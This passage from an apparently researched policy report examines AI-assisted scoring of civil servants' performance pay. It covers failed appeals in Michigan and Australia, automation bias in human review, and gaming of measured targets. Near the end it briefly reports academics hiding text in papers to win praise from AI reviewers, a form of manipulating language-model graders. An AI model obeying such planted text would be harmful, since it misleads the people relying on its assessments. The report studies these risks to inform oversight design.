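In Michigan and Australia, by contrast, successful appeals did not stop agencies from repeating their mistakes. Judges rejected nearly all of the Michigan agency's fraud findings that reached them, but the agency kept making such findings. It had little financial reason to stop. A state fund that collects penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS. In Australia, the government lost 220 cases at the first level of the tribunal and, by Carney's account, never appealed one to the second level, where the rulings against it would have become public. The inquiry found that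 the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to the Canberra Times.

The decision-makers in both places could lose an appeal, pay back one person and carry on. A ministry could do the same if its own grievance committee meets in private and its bonus budget is fixed. The manager who misjudged an official loses nothing when the bonus is restored. Appeals seem more likely to deter mistakes where an outsider decides, the result is public and the employer has to recheck similar cases. The US government's new appraisal rules move away from these conditions.

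### Appeals as a warning

Appeals can also reveal a fault that affects far more people than those who complain, and here the evidence is much stronger. Michigan judges identified such a fault about seven months after MiDAS went into use. On 29 April 2014, administrative law judge Winston Wheaton threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had truthfully told the agency that he had quit his job. Wheaton blamed a "glitch" in the new system. In July another judge wrote that MiDAS could not read the information claimants had supplied, and in January 2015 a third found that it could not process a form because the claimant had faxed it. *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation republished by Government Technology, describes these rulings.

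The agency kept issuing automatic findings until August 2015, more than 15 months after Wheaton's ruling. The complete review took another two years and came only after an audit, lawsuits, press reports and pressure from Representative Sander Levin. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the litigation began, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

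On 8 March 2017, Carney issued the first of five decisions explaining why Australia's scheme was unlawful, but the scheme ran for another two years and eight months. The manager of the government's appeals branch told the public inquiry that she had not read a key 2017 ruling, because a branch of 40 could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year (The New Daily, 2023). Even with that workload, a ruling that a method is unlawful deserves different treatment from one about a single claimant's rent. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes a Federal Court judge who later said that the government could have avoided the hardship if it had heeded the tribunal or appealed to a court. Several of the inquiry's 57 recommendations aim to stop officials ignoring such rulings, and the government accepted 49 of the 57 in full.

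In both countries a few appeals were enough to expose the fault, so appeals can still work as a warning even when they catch few mistakes. Such a warning should have prompted a full recalculation, but nobody had to ask whether a ruling applied to other people. Houston's school district had the same attitude when it refused to recalculate one teacher's score.

Michigan's judges saw thousands of fraud cases, but a ministry that upholds one or two appraisal grievances a year cannot tell a faulty system from a one-off mistake. Patterns would show up only if someone collected grievances from every office that used the same software. The personnel authority, FAHR, would be the natural place to do this in the UAE. Even pooled grievances would miss a fault like the D.C. typo, which gave nobody grounds for complaint that an appeal panel could recognise.

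### Being heard

People may value a hearing even if it does not change the result. In a 1990 laboratory experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students had to meet a work target. Those who could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target judged the process fairest. Those who could speak only afterwards, when it was too late to change the target, still judged it fairer than students who had no say.

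The result supports giving officials a chance to comment on a rating, preferably before it becomes final. But an employer could use an appeal that has no power to change ratings to make a bad system feel fair. The effect may also not last among officials. The students did a small task in a single day with no money at stake, while an official who loses a bonus has months to find out whether anyone took the complaint seriously.

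Delay can undermine even a fair hearing. The National Education Policy Center (2017) describes a teacher who was dismissed by the D.C. schools under then-chancellor Michelle Rhee and won his dispute after nine years. His case counts as a successful appeal, but neither the reversal rate nor the catch rate measures how long he waited.

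## Do human reviewers correct the machine?

Since appeals reach only a small share of wrong decisions, much depends on the person who checks a score before it takes effect. Article 22 of the GDPR provides for human intervention, and the AI Act requires human oversight. In the United States and Britain, the strictest safeguards may not apply if a manager gives a proposed rating real thought. These rules are all based on the assumption that people notice when software is wrong and then change the result.

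Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, including a failure to look for further information that would expose bad advice, according to *Computer Says No* (2021). Algorithm aversion is the rejection of good advice because a machine gave it. Some reviewers instead show selective adherence, accepting advice that fits their existing views and discarding the rest. A manager who does this may overrule the software often and so look independent.

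### Advice that fits what the manager already thinks

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published the best-known test of these habits in government. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants evaluated teachers after seeing a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, confirmed this and also found selective adherence, meaning that participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. They did so whether they believed the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

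The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold in a ministry that has not had a similar scandal.

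In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the ones that matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

This matters a great deal for pay, because the reviewer usually knows the person being scored. Suppose a model rates a team of 20 and gets eight people wrong, with the mistakes spread evenly. The manager thinks highly of ten of the 20, accepts every wrong score that fits that opinion and corrects every one that does not:

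| | Model's mistakes | Mistakes left after review |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people the manager rates highly | 2 too low, 2 too high | 2 too high |
| Ten people the manager rates poorly | 2 too low, 2 too high | 2 too low |

The review has halved the number of mistakes, but every remaining mistake now either benefits the manager's favourites or harms other employees. An employer that counted only corrections would see the improvement and miss this bias.

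### What reviewers did with wrong scores

The closest recent experiment to a pay review is a study from Greece, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). It asked education experts to review pupils' work that carried a deliberately wrong mark, and varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient and whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from another person. The reviewers were 1,339 serving teachers, according to Silicon Canals. In one example it describes, the screen showed teachers everything they needed to find the mistake. Four of the five parts of an exercise were ticked as correct, so the work deserved eight points, but the mark beside it was five.

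Goulas and his co-authors measured how far each teacher's revised mark still was from the fair one. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that this gap was 22% larger when a harsh mark carried the AI label. If teachers left a colleague's harsh mark one point short on average, they would leave one labelled as AI's about 1.2 points short. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks. Teachers were grading children they did not know, so the figure may not carry over to managers rating colleagues. The direction is still bad news for officials, because reviewers left more of the AI's error in place when it hurt the person being scored. Scepticism about AI would not necessarily help, because teachers in the study said they distrusted it, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

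These results conflict with the Dutch ones less than they seem to. Both experiments compared a machine's advice with a person's. A reviewer who trusts both equally shows no automation bias on that test but may still approve many wrong scores.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States chose candidates to interview for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to pick three people from five résumés. Two white candidates and two from another group were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants chose the two groups at about the same rate. When the AI was biased, they copied its bias. For high-status jobs, they picked mostly white candidates in 49% of rounds without advice, 75% when the AI moderately favoured white candidates, and 90% when it recommended only white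 candidates. People who had hired before did no better, and even those who thought the advice was poor moved towards it.

Because the candidates were equally good, following the AI in any single round was defensible. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up the rounds, which a manager reviewing eight people cannot do. Participants were also recruited online and had little at stake.

Professionals with money at stake followed AI much less, but it still influenced them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 personnel and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with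 a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, although the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. With the generic AI, their choices shifted against women and Italians.

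Reviewers can also reject a correct pay score and replace it with a wrong one. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

One experiment did involve ratings that set pay. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), human managers paid workers an average of 29 cents a round, while one of the AI systems, which put 88% of evaluations in the middle category, paid 18 cents. Humans working with AI paid 26 cents, not reliably different from humans alone, so they did not simply adopt the machine's bunched ratings. It is less clear whether they corrected them, because the researchers compared pay with workers' opinions of their own competence,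 and Rilke and Sliwka found that human raters tend to be generous when a bonus depends on their ratings.

Most writing on oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Field evidence is thinner and often anecdotal. In *Fault Lines* (2026), which draws on interviews about AI in the UK public sector, one participant described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, it described something completely different, which might otherwise have led to the wrong care plan. Evidence from Michigan's fraud system covers more cases and is less encouraging. The agency later reversed findings that had gone to an investigator at about half the rate of those the computer had made alone. Investigators may have received different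 kinds of case, but even if their review accounts for the whole difference, nearly half the findings they handled were wrong.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, argues that these failures undermine the policy of requiring human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the checking expected of them. He also found that the requirement makes flawed software look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person has the final word. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency that chose the software and the company that sold it.

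Rules on AI in personnel decisions give this argument some support. Under OPM's advice on hiring tools, for example, an employer may not have to test a tool if there is an independent reviewer. Reviewers also reassure people. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents chose between descriptions of jobs with different hiring processes. They were 29 percentage points more likely to choose a job if a human made the decision after an AI suggestion than if AI decided alone. This effect was bigger than that of a right to appeal or an audit for bias. An employer could therefore win applicants' trust by adding a reviewer who never corrects the AI.

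The best evidence against the first half of Green's argument comes from an earlier study. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave the staff wrong scores for some families. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The finding is hard to dismiss because these were real decisions by experienced staff. Unlike many reviewers, however, they also had the caller's account and access to the family's records.

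*The red flag for AI?*, a commentary, argues that having a genuinely different model do the checking could provide the same benefit as a human reviewer without the delay. That might work for arithmetic and missing data, but it looks doubtful for judgements of quality, because the models that marked British students' assignments often erred in the same direction.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human checks work, and the public would review both before the agency went ahead. A ministry would find this demanding, but it is reasonable. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's EU Policy Lab, summarises the study of personnel and banking staff and similarly concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.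 Green makes a strong case against letting a reviewer replace other safeguards, but a much weaker one against having a reviewer, since someone has to be able to correct a wrong score, and the hotline staff showed that people sometimes can.

### Judging the work before seeing the score

A manager who records a rating before seeing the software's can compare the two. In the résumé experiment, every participant judged the first set of candidates without AI and showed no racial preference, then followed biased advice in later rounds. Judging fairly once did not protect them, so a manager would need to rate each official before seeing that official's score. The system should lock and date the manager's rating, along with a sentence or two of reasons, before showing its own. The employer could then see how often managers moved towards the software's rating. Green doubts that deciding first is enough,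 and it would not correct a manager's own prejudice. It would also take up much of the time that the software was supposed to save.

### Time, and evidence from outside the system

Reviewers often have little time. Green told the Financial Times that they are "on a tight schedule" with many cases, according to Hindi (2025), in *Green*. Time pressure and complex tasks both increase reliance on software, according to research that De-Arteaga and her co-authors review. If a calibration committee spent one eight-hour day on a ministry of 200 people, it would have 2.4 minutes for each, enough to notice an unusual score but not to read the person's work.

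Reviewers also need material that the model did not produce. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether documents in debt cases met a list of requirements, with an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement. The explanations given to police officers had not helped, probably because they were more output from the same system, whereas a citation lets reviewers check a claim against its source.

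The reviewer of a pay score should receive the original records, such as the survey behind a satisfaction figure or the full report that a model marked. The employer should set a minimum review time for each person. On appeal, a second reviewer should rate the work without knowing the disputed score or the first manager's view of it.

Giving reviewers more time does not help if they receive the wrong cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends for review. Some employers will ask managers to check only the scores that the model marks as uncertain, so managers will miss every mistake the model makes with confidence. Injazati's calibration committee must review everyone in Levels 1 and 5, but that rule does not cover the official whom the wrong satisfaction entry moved from Level 4 to Level 3. Reviewers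 should also check a random sample from the middle levels and everyone within a point or two of a boundary.

### Making a correction as easy as an approval

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a task much like checking a performance entry. The 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and judged whether a value an AI had extracted was accurate. They accepted more mistakes when correcting them took more effort. Their existing attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of whether they spotted errors.

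Many personnel systems would create this imbalance by letting reviewers approve a rating with one click but requiring a form to change it. The employer should ask for the same short reasons whether a reviewer approves or changes the rating. The review also has to happen before the score affects pay. The Global Privacy Assembly, an association of data protection authorities, said in 2025 that oversight is unlikely to be meaningful if people can seek a remedy only after a decision has affected them.

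A quota can stop a reviewer from changing an official's level, even if the review rules stay the same. If Level 4 is full, a manager who finds the missing three points of staff satisfaction can correct the score but may still have to leave the official in Level 3. Corrections of proven mistakes should not count toward the quota. Washington's schools in effect followed this rule when they raised the ratings of underrated teachers without lowering those of overrated ones.

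### What happens to a manager who disagrees

Houston pressed its principals to bring their own ratings of teachers into line with the algorithm's, an extreme case of a common pressure. Professionals in the Italian and German study saw their job as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their idea of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Workers also respond to what evaluators might think of them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied on AI recommendations about 14% less when they knew personnel evaluators would see how much they relied on them. A ministry that reported managers' "deviations from the system" to their superiors could expect managers to rely on the AI more.

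Accountability is not itself the problem, since people who expect to answer for their decisions examine them more thoroughly, according to *Computer Says No*. Because of selective adherence, someone should also review managers' overrides. The employer should ask managers to justify how they reached a rating and should leave their rate of agreement with the software out of their own appraisals. Someone outside the management line could examine samples of both approvals and changes, and compare the results for men and women or for different offices.

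Megalokonomou has complained that human oversight is assumed to work "instead of being tested". Ministries could test it cheaply. Each year, the personnel department could plant 20 deliberately wrong scores among the real ones, half too high and half too low, and withdraw them before they affected anyone's pay. If managers corrected 15 of the 20, but only five of the ten that were too low, the department would know that they had missed half of the mistakes that would have cost staff money.

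## Do civil servants game performance pay, and do explanations help them do it?

Gaming means raising a measured score without improving the work behind it. A reviewer can check a score carefully and still approve a wrong one if someone has manipulated the underlying figures. Gaming usually favours the person scored, unlike the honest mistakes that officials want to contest. Employers' best argument for refusing to explain scores is that staff who understand them will game them. That argument holds only if officials do game performance pay and explanations make the gaming worse.

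### Why effort moves to what the employer can measure

Economists had long treated a bonus as a way to get more effort from employees while putting some risk on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that most jobs consist of several tasks, so a bonus also changes how people divide their attention. Suppose an official can divide the week between closing files and training new colleagues. Each hour on files raises the official's pay by *a*, and each hour of training by *b*. If the two tasks are equally tiring, the official will do both only if *a* equals *b*. If the employer cannot measure training, *b* is zero, and any positive *a* leads the official to spend every hour on files.

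If the employer needs both tasks and can measure only one, the best contract may therefore be a fixed salary, even though the count of files is accurate and staff respond strongly to money. The proof assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and do not much mind how they divide it, which seems a fair description of many civil servants. In less extreme cases, the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonus should be for every task that competes with it for time. The employer can also split the job, so that one official closes files for a bonus and another trains colleagues for a fixed salary.

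Anyone can work out these rates from the UAE's published formula. In the Injazati example, each extra percentage point of recorded staff satisfaction added 2.1 points to the official's total, nearly three times as much as one step up to "proficient" in a competency. Training a colleague added nothing. An official just short of Level 4 could therefore see that raising recorded satisfaction would help them reach it and training a colleague would not.

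### Services that met their targets

The best-documented gaming involves whole organisations. A US federal job-training programme gave local agencies extra money for meeting standards, such as the share of trainees who had a job when they left the programme. Agencies had some say over when to record that a trainee had left. For example, an agency that needs 60% might have recorded 100 leavers, 62 of them in work, and have ten more people who have finished their training without finding a job. Recording those ten now would lower its rate to 56% and lose it the award, but it can keep the award by waiting until the next year's count begins.

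Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies timed their reports to maximise their awards, which damaged the programme's real goal. The federal government revised its measures, local managers learned to game the new ones, and the government had to revise them again.

Gaming is hard to prove because people hide it. Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* proposes an indirect test. A good measure rises and falls with what the employer cares about before any money depends on it. If that correlation weakens once money is at stake, people are probably gaming the measure. Data from a public agency fitted this prediction. A ministry could run the same test on an AI score by collecting it for a year before tying pay to it.

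England's National Health Service (NHS) used targets on a much larger scale in the early 2000s, and managers whose hospitals failed could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, argued that the regime assumed that the measured part of a service could stand for the whole and that gaming did not matter. The first assumption was a problem at one eye hospital, where the target covered the wait for a first appointment but not for follow-ups. A parliamentary committee heard in 2003 that the hospital had met the target by delaying and cancelling follow-ups, and that at least 25 patients had lost their sight as a result.

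The regime also produced real gains. The health writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted by LSE, Bevan's university, had no doubt that it worked because waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily". In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) compared UK countries that shared a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Only England used the target in a public ranking of services, and its services reported improvements that the others did not match. But some English services also recorded implausibly many responses just inside eight minutes.

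*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, also by Bevan and Hood, explains why outsiders struggle to tell success from gaming. An organisation that reports meeting a target may be performing well. It may instead have neglected unmeasured work, met the letter of the target while missing its purpose, or falsified the figures. A ministry that looks only at rising scores cannot tell these four cases apart.

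At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, people's pay depended on waiting times that were falsely reported. The Phoenix hospital reported that veterans waited 24 days on average for a first primary care appointment, but investigators sampled 226 of them and found an average wait of 115 days, according to Government Executive's *Inspector General Confirms Vets Waited 115 Days for Care in Phoenix* (2014).

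The final report, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), describes how staff produced such figures. For existing patients, the software counted the wait from the date the patient wanted to be seen. Of 40 schedulers and supervisors, 30 said they did not enter that date. Typically, a scheduler found an open slot, asked the veteran whether it would do, and then entered the slot's date as the one the veteran had wanted. This recorded a wait of zero, and two-thirds of existing patients' primary care appointments in the 2013 financial year showed no wait. Other staff kept requests on paper in their desks, so the software did not count those waits. More than 3,500 waiting veterans were not on the official list.

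The hospital's director wrote in a self-assessment for that year that the wait for a new patient's appointment had improved by 1400%, from 338 days to 22. The hospital could not produce data to support the 338-day figure. The director's resulting rating brought a 1.5% raise and an award of $8,495, about 5% of salary, but the VA later withdrew both. Part of doctors' performance pay also depended on how soon they had a free appointment. One scheduler said that nurses and doctors had told staff to cancel appointments to keep slots open.

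Pay was one pressure among several, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the falsification the bonuses caused. Managers' performance contracts included a 14-day wait goal, posters around the hospital showed which clinics were succeeding, and supervisors told schedulers to "fix" long waits. The falsification extended well beyond Phoenix. At another Arizona clinic, the VA Office of Inspector General confirmed that managers had told schedulers to "zero out" waits, and 76% of appointments there were recorded as having no wait.

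### Where performance pay worked

Bonuses can also get officials to do more of what a government wants. For *Tax Farming Redux*, Khan, Khwaja and Olken worked with the Pakistani province of Punjab, whose property tax department had 482 local units. They randomly assigned 218 of them, with about 550 staff, to one of three bonus schemes for two years. On average, a unit's three officials shared 30% of any tax they collected above a benchmark based on past revenue, and many at least doubled their salaries.

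| Scheme | What determined the bonus | Current-year revenue in the second year, compared with units without a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Revenue above the benchmark | 16% higher |
| Revenue plus | The same, plus or minus three-quarters of base salary, depending on taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments | 8% higher |
| Flexible bonus | Many criteria, adjusted by the department's own judgement | 4% higher, which could be chance |

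The simplest formula did best. The scheme most like an ordinary staff appraisal, with many criteria and room for judgement, raised little or no extra revenue, and taxpayers there thought less of the department than those in units without bonuses. Across the three schemes, a survey of more than 16,000 taxpayers found no general fall in satisfaction, and assessments were as accurate as before.

The extra revenue came from a small number of valuable properties that officials reassessed correctly. Most owners paid the same tax as before, but in the survey they reported that the going rate for a bribe had risen by about a third, an increase that no bonus formula counted. An official who takes a bribe to undervalue a house gives up the bonus on the missing tax, so the bribe now has to make up for the lost bonus.

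British job centres offered much smaller bonuses, with weaker results. Burgess, Propper and colleagues (2012), in *Incentives in the Public Sector*, studied a one-year scheme that began in April 2002 in 17 of the 90 districts of Jobcentre Plus, the agency that found work for unemployed people and paid their benefits. Staff could earn between £750 and £3,750, depending on grade, if their district met all five targets. The agency could easily count the people it placed in work precisely, but it relied on surveys, "mystery shoppers" and checks on samples of cases to measure the quality of service.

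On average the bonuses had no effect. They raised job placements in small teams and lowered them in large ones, probably because one person in a district of up to 1,535 staff could barely affect the result and left the effort to others. Quality hardly changed, although multitasking theory predicts a fall as staff chase placements. The quality measures were rough and could have missed a modest decline. The study also had no data from before the scheme, so Burgess and colleagues compared districts matched on other characteristics. Team size would be worth checking in Greece, where a bonus that motivates staff in a small municipal office might not motivate those in a large hospital.

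Private job-placement firms paid by results behaved more as the theory predicts. Koning and Heinrich (2013) found that they picked easier clients, although this had little effect on overall outcomes. When the whole payment depended on results, more of the readily employable clients found work, but their jobs lasted no longer.

The Washington, D.C., schools, whose rating errors went uncorrected for months, also provide some of the strongest evidence that ratings can improve public employees' work. *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) compared teachers who scored just above and just below the boundaries between rating bands. A teacher who scores 249 differs little from one who scores 250, but the first faced dismissal unless they improved within a year, and the second faced no such threat. Any difference in what the two groups did next is probably an effect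 of the threat.

In the system's second year, after the first dismissals for repeated low ratings, teachers just below the line were 11 percentage points more likely to leave. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points (0.27 of a standard deviation) higher the next year than similar teachers above the line. At the top of the scale, a second top rating in a row could bring a permanent raise of up to $27,000 a year. Teachers who narrowly earned their first top rating scored 10.9 points higher the next year than those who narrowly missed it, but this result is less certain because it shrinks when the comparison includes only teachers very close to the line.

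Raters might have been lenient with colleagues who had a lot to lose, so Dee and Wyckoff examined each part of the score. The threatened teachers' pupils did better in tests, which no rater could influence. Top-scoring teachers gained only in the parts that people rated, although visiting experts and the schools' own administrators recorded similar gains. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), which reviews education research for the US government, judged that the paper did not meet its standards because it lacked the information needed to check that the groups were comparable at the start.

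These averages combine very different responses. *Differential Responses to Teacher Evaluation Incentives* (Blazar, Adnot and colleagues, 2024) examined the same system up to 2019. White teachers in their first four years improved by 0.6 of a standard deviation when threatened with dismissal. Black teachers at the same stage received the most threats and the fewest offers of a raise, and responded to neither. Blazar and colleagues suggest that people respond to an incentive only if they expect to succeed. If so, a scheme that staff cannot understand may get less effort from those who already doubt that it will treat them fairly.

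Reviews of the wider research are lukewarm about performance pay. A 2005 OECD report, *Performance-related Pay Policies for Government Employees*, concluded that the money itself motivated few officials, and that any benefit came mostly from what the schemes made managers do, such as agreeing goals and discussing them with staff. Perry, Engbers and Jun's 2009 review of 57 studies, *Back to the Future?*, concluded that performance-related pay had repeatedly failed to deliver what governments expected, though it did better in lower-level jobs with clear responsibilities.

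A 2012 World Bank review by Hasnain, Manning and Pierskalla was more positive. Of its 68 better-designed studies, 46 found that performance pay helped. But 66 of the 68 concerned work with visible results, such as teaching, health care and collecting taxes. There is almost no good evidence either way for officials who draft policy or handle varied cases, whose work might be the most tempting to grade with a language model. Even in teaching, the average effect on pupils' results is small, about 0.04 of a standard deviation, according to a meta-analysis that Blazar and colleagues cite.

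### What changes when a model does the grading

A scheduler who enters a false date knows that it is false. Gaming a language model's score is less clear-cut, because an official can use a chatbot to improve the work or only its appearance. Using it to find a gap in a draft report improves the report, while using it to describe an ordinary year in impressive terms only games the appraisal.

Self-assessments are the most exposed to gaming. Before language models, a detailed, specific account took time to write and was easier for people who had done more, so it was some evidence of their work. Galdin and Silbert's 2025 paper *Making Talk Cheap* studied written job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for work. Employers had been willing to pay more for workers whose applications were tailored to the job, but not after language models arrived. In a simulation where applications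 no longer carried any information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effect on appraisals should be smaller because managers, unlike employers on Freelancer.com, know the people they are assessing. It would be closer to the simulated effect if a model rated hundreds of self-assessments without input from a manager who knew the work.

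Models may also be biased towards writing that resembles their own, as research on teaching feedback suggested. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, another 2025 paper, simulated recruitment for 24 occupations. Applicants who used the employer's screening model to write their résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Applicants can benefit from this bias without cheating. Simple changes to the screening model cut the bias by more than half.

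People also adjust their behaviour to the criteria they assume an AI uses. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. Those who believed that AI would assess them emphasised their analytical qualities and played down intuition and emotion, because they assumed that AI gave more weight to analysis. If a ministry refuses to disclose its model's criteria, staff will therefore shape their submissions to a guess, and those who guess wrong will lose money.

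Some people go further than shaping. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden text intended to win praise from AI reviewers. The writers were academics, whose careers depend on good reviews. In a civil service of thousands, someone would very likely try something similar if a month's pay depended on the result.

### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

Ederer, Holden and Meyer make the theoretical case for secrecy in their 2018 paper *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*. Staff know things their employer does not, such as which of two tasks is easier this year. If the employer announces how much each task will count, staff put their effort into the easier one. If the employer instead says that one of the two tasks will decide most of the bonus, but does not reveal which until December, a cautious official will do some of both.

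This protection costs the employer money, because pay now depends partly on luck and staff who dislike risk will want compensation. Secrecy is more likely to be worth that cost when the employer badly needs both tasks done, staff only slightly prefer one of them, staff are very risk-averse, and errors in measuring the two tasks are small or tend to go in the same direction.

In this model, staff know both tasks and the possible weights. The only thing they don't know is which weights will be drawn, and the employer need not hide those once the year is over. In one version the employer chooses the weights after seeing everyone's results, but a public authority could hardly do that, since it would in effect be choosing whom to pay.

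Direct evidence from Colombia shows that revealing exact weights can do harm. The government used interviews about people's homes and living conditions to calculate a poverty score, and households below a cut-off qualified for benefits. Camacho and Conover's *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011) found that scores suddenly began to bunch just below the cut-off when local officials received the formula. The bunching was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive. The officials were not scoring themselves, but a pay formula with sharp bands creates the same temptation to manipulate scores, especially if employees enter their own results, as they do in Injazati.

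Kleinberg and Raghavan approached the problem from the other side. Their 2019 paper, *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, works out when a scoring rule that everyone knows will still lead people to do real work. The idea can be applied to a permit office that scores its staff on two measures, the number of permits processed and a quality check:

| One hour spent on | Points on the permit count | Points on the quality check |
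|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 6 | 5 |
| Picking out easy applications | 10 | 0 |
| Tidying the paperwork that checkers look at | 0 | 8 |

If only the count matters, an official earns 10 points an hour by picking easy applications and 6 by working carefully. If the two measures have equal weight, careful work earns 5.5 points an hour and the two shortcuts earn 5 and 4. An official who knows the exact formula will then work carefully, as they will whenever the weight on the count is between one-third and five-ninths.

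If the quality check is poorer, so that an hour of careful work adds only 3 points to it, one of the shortcuts beats careful work whatever weights the employer chooses. In an office like this one, the employer can test whether suitable weights exist by dividing what careful work adds to each measure by what the best shortcut adds, then summing the results. Suitable weights exist if the sum is at least 1. With the good check it is 6/10 + 5/8 = 1.225, and with the poorer one it is 6/10 + 3/8 = 0.975.

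Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if any reasonable scoring rule can encourage the effort an employer wants, a simple weighted sum can too. So an employer does not need a complicated model to discourage shortcuts, but it needs measures that careful work improves almost as much as shortcuts do. The result assumes that the employer knows what each kind of effort achieves, and few ministries know this.

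*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports similar evidence from a field experiment in Kenya. The researchers paid people according to how they used their phones and sometimes told them the payment rule. Rules designed to rely less on behaviour that was easy to fake worked better than standard ones.

### Criteria, weights and explanations afterwards

Employers who object to explaining scores often don't distinguish between three kinds of disclosure with quite different risks: the criteria in advance, the exact weights, and the basis of one person's score after the year has ended.

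Staff who don't know the criteria cannot do what the employer is paying for. Dee and Wyckoff argue that teachers respond more when they understand how their effort leads to the goal, and credit the Washington system with stating its expectations clearly. But staff also change their behaviour to impress observers. Phipps and Wiseman (2021), in *Enacting the Rubric*, studied the same school system. By Blazar and colleagues' account, they found that teachers improved most when they expected an observation, mainly in easier things such as classroom routines and less in the rigour of their teaching. The school system limited this without hiding its criteria by announcing only the first of each teacher's five observations.

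The case for publishing exact weights is less clear. The Colombian formula was easy to manipulate because officials could alter the answers and few people would notice. The Punjab revenue scheme explained to tax officials exactly how their bonus worked and still did best, partly because taxpayers paid into a bank, which gave the treasury its own record. So the danger depends largely on who controls the data. Keeping the weights secret would have changed nothing in Phoenix, where schedulers knew the target and could type in any date they liked. Where staff enter their own results and nobody checks them, a ministry has a reason to be cautious about publishing weights, but checking the entries would protect it better.

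An explanation given after the year is over cannot help officials game that year's score, but it might help them game the next one, depending on what it contains. Learning that someone recorded a satisfaction gain of 8% as 5% would not help anyone inflate a survey. A counterfactual explanation from a language model could be more useful for gaming. If it shows that a longer report would have scored higher, staff will write longer reports. But length has little to do with quality, so the explanation also exposes a validity error that has already cost officials money and that the ministry ought to fix.

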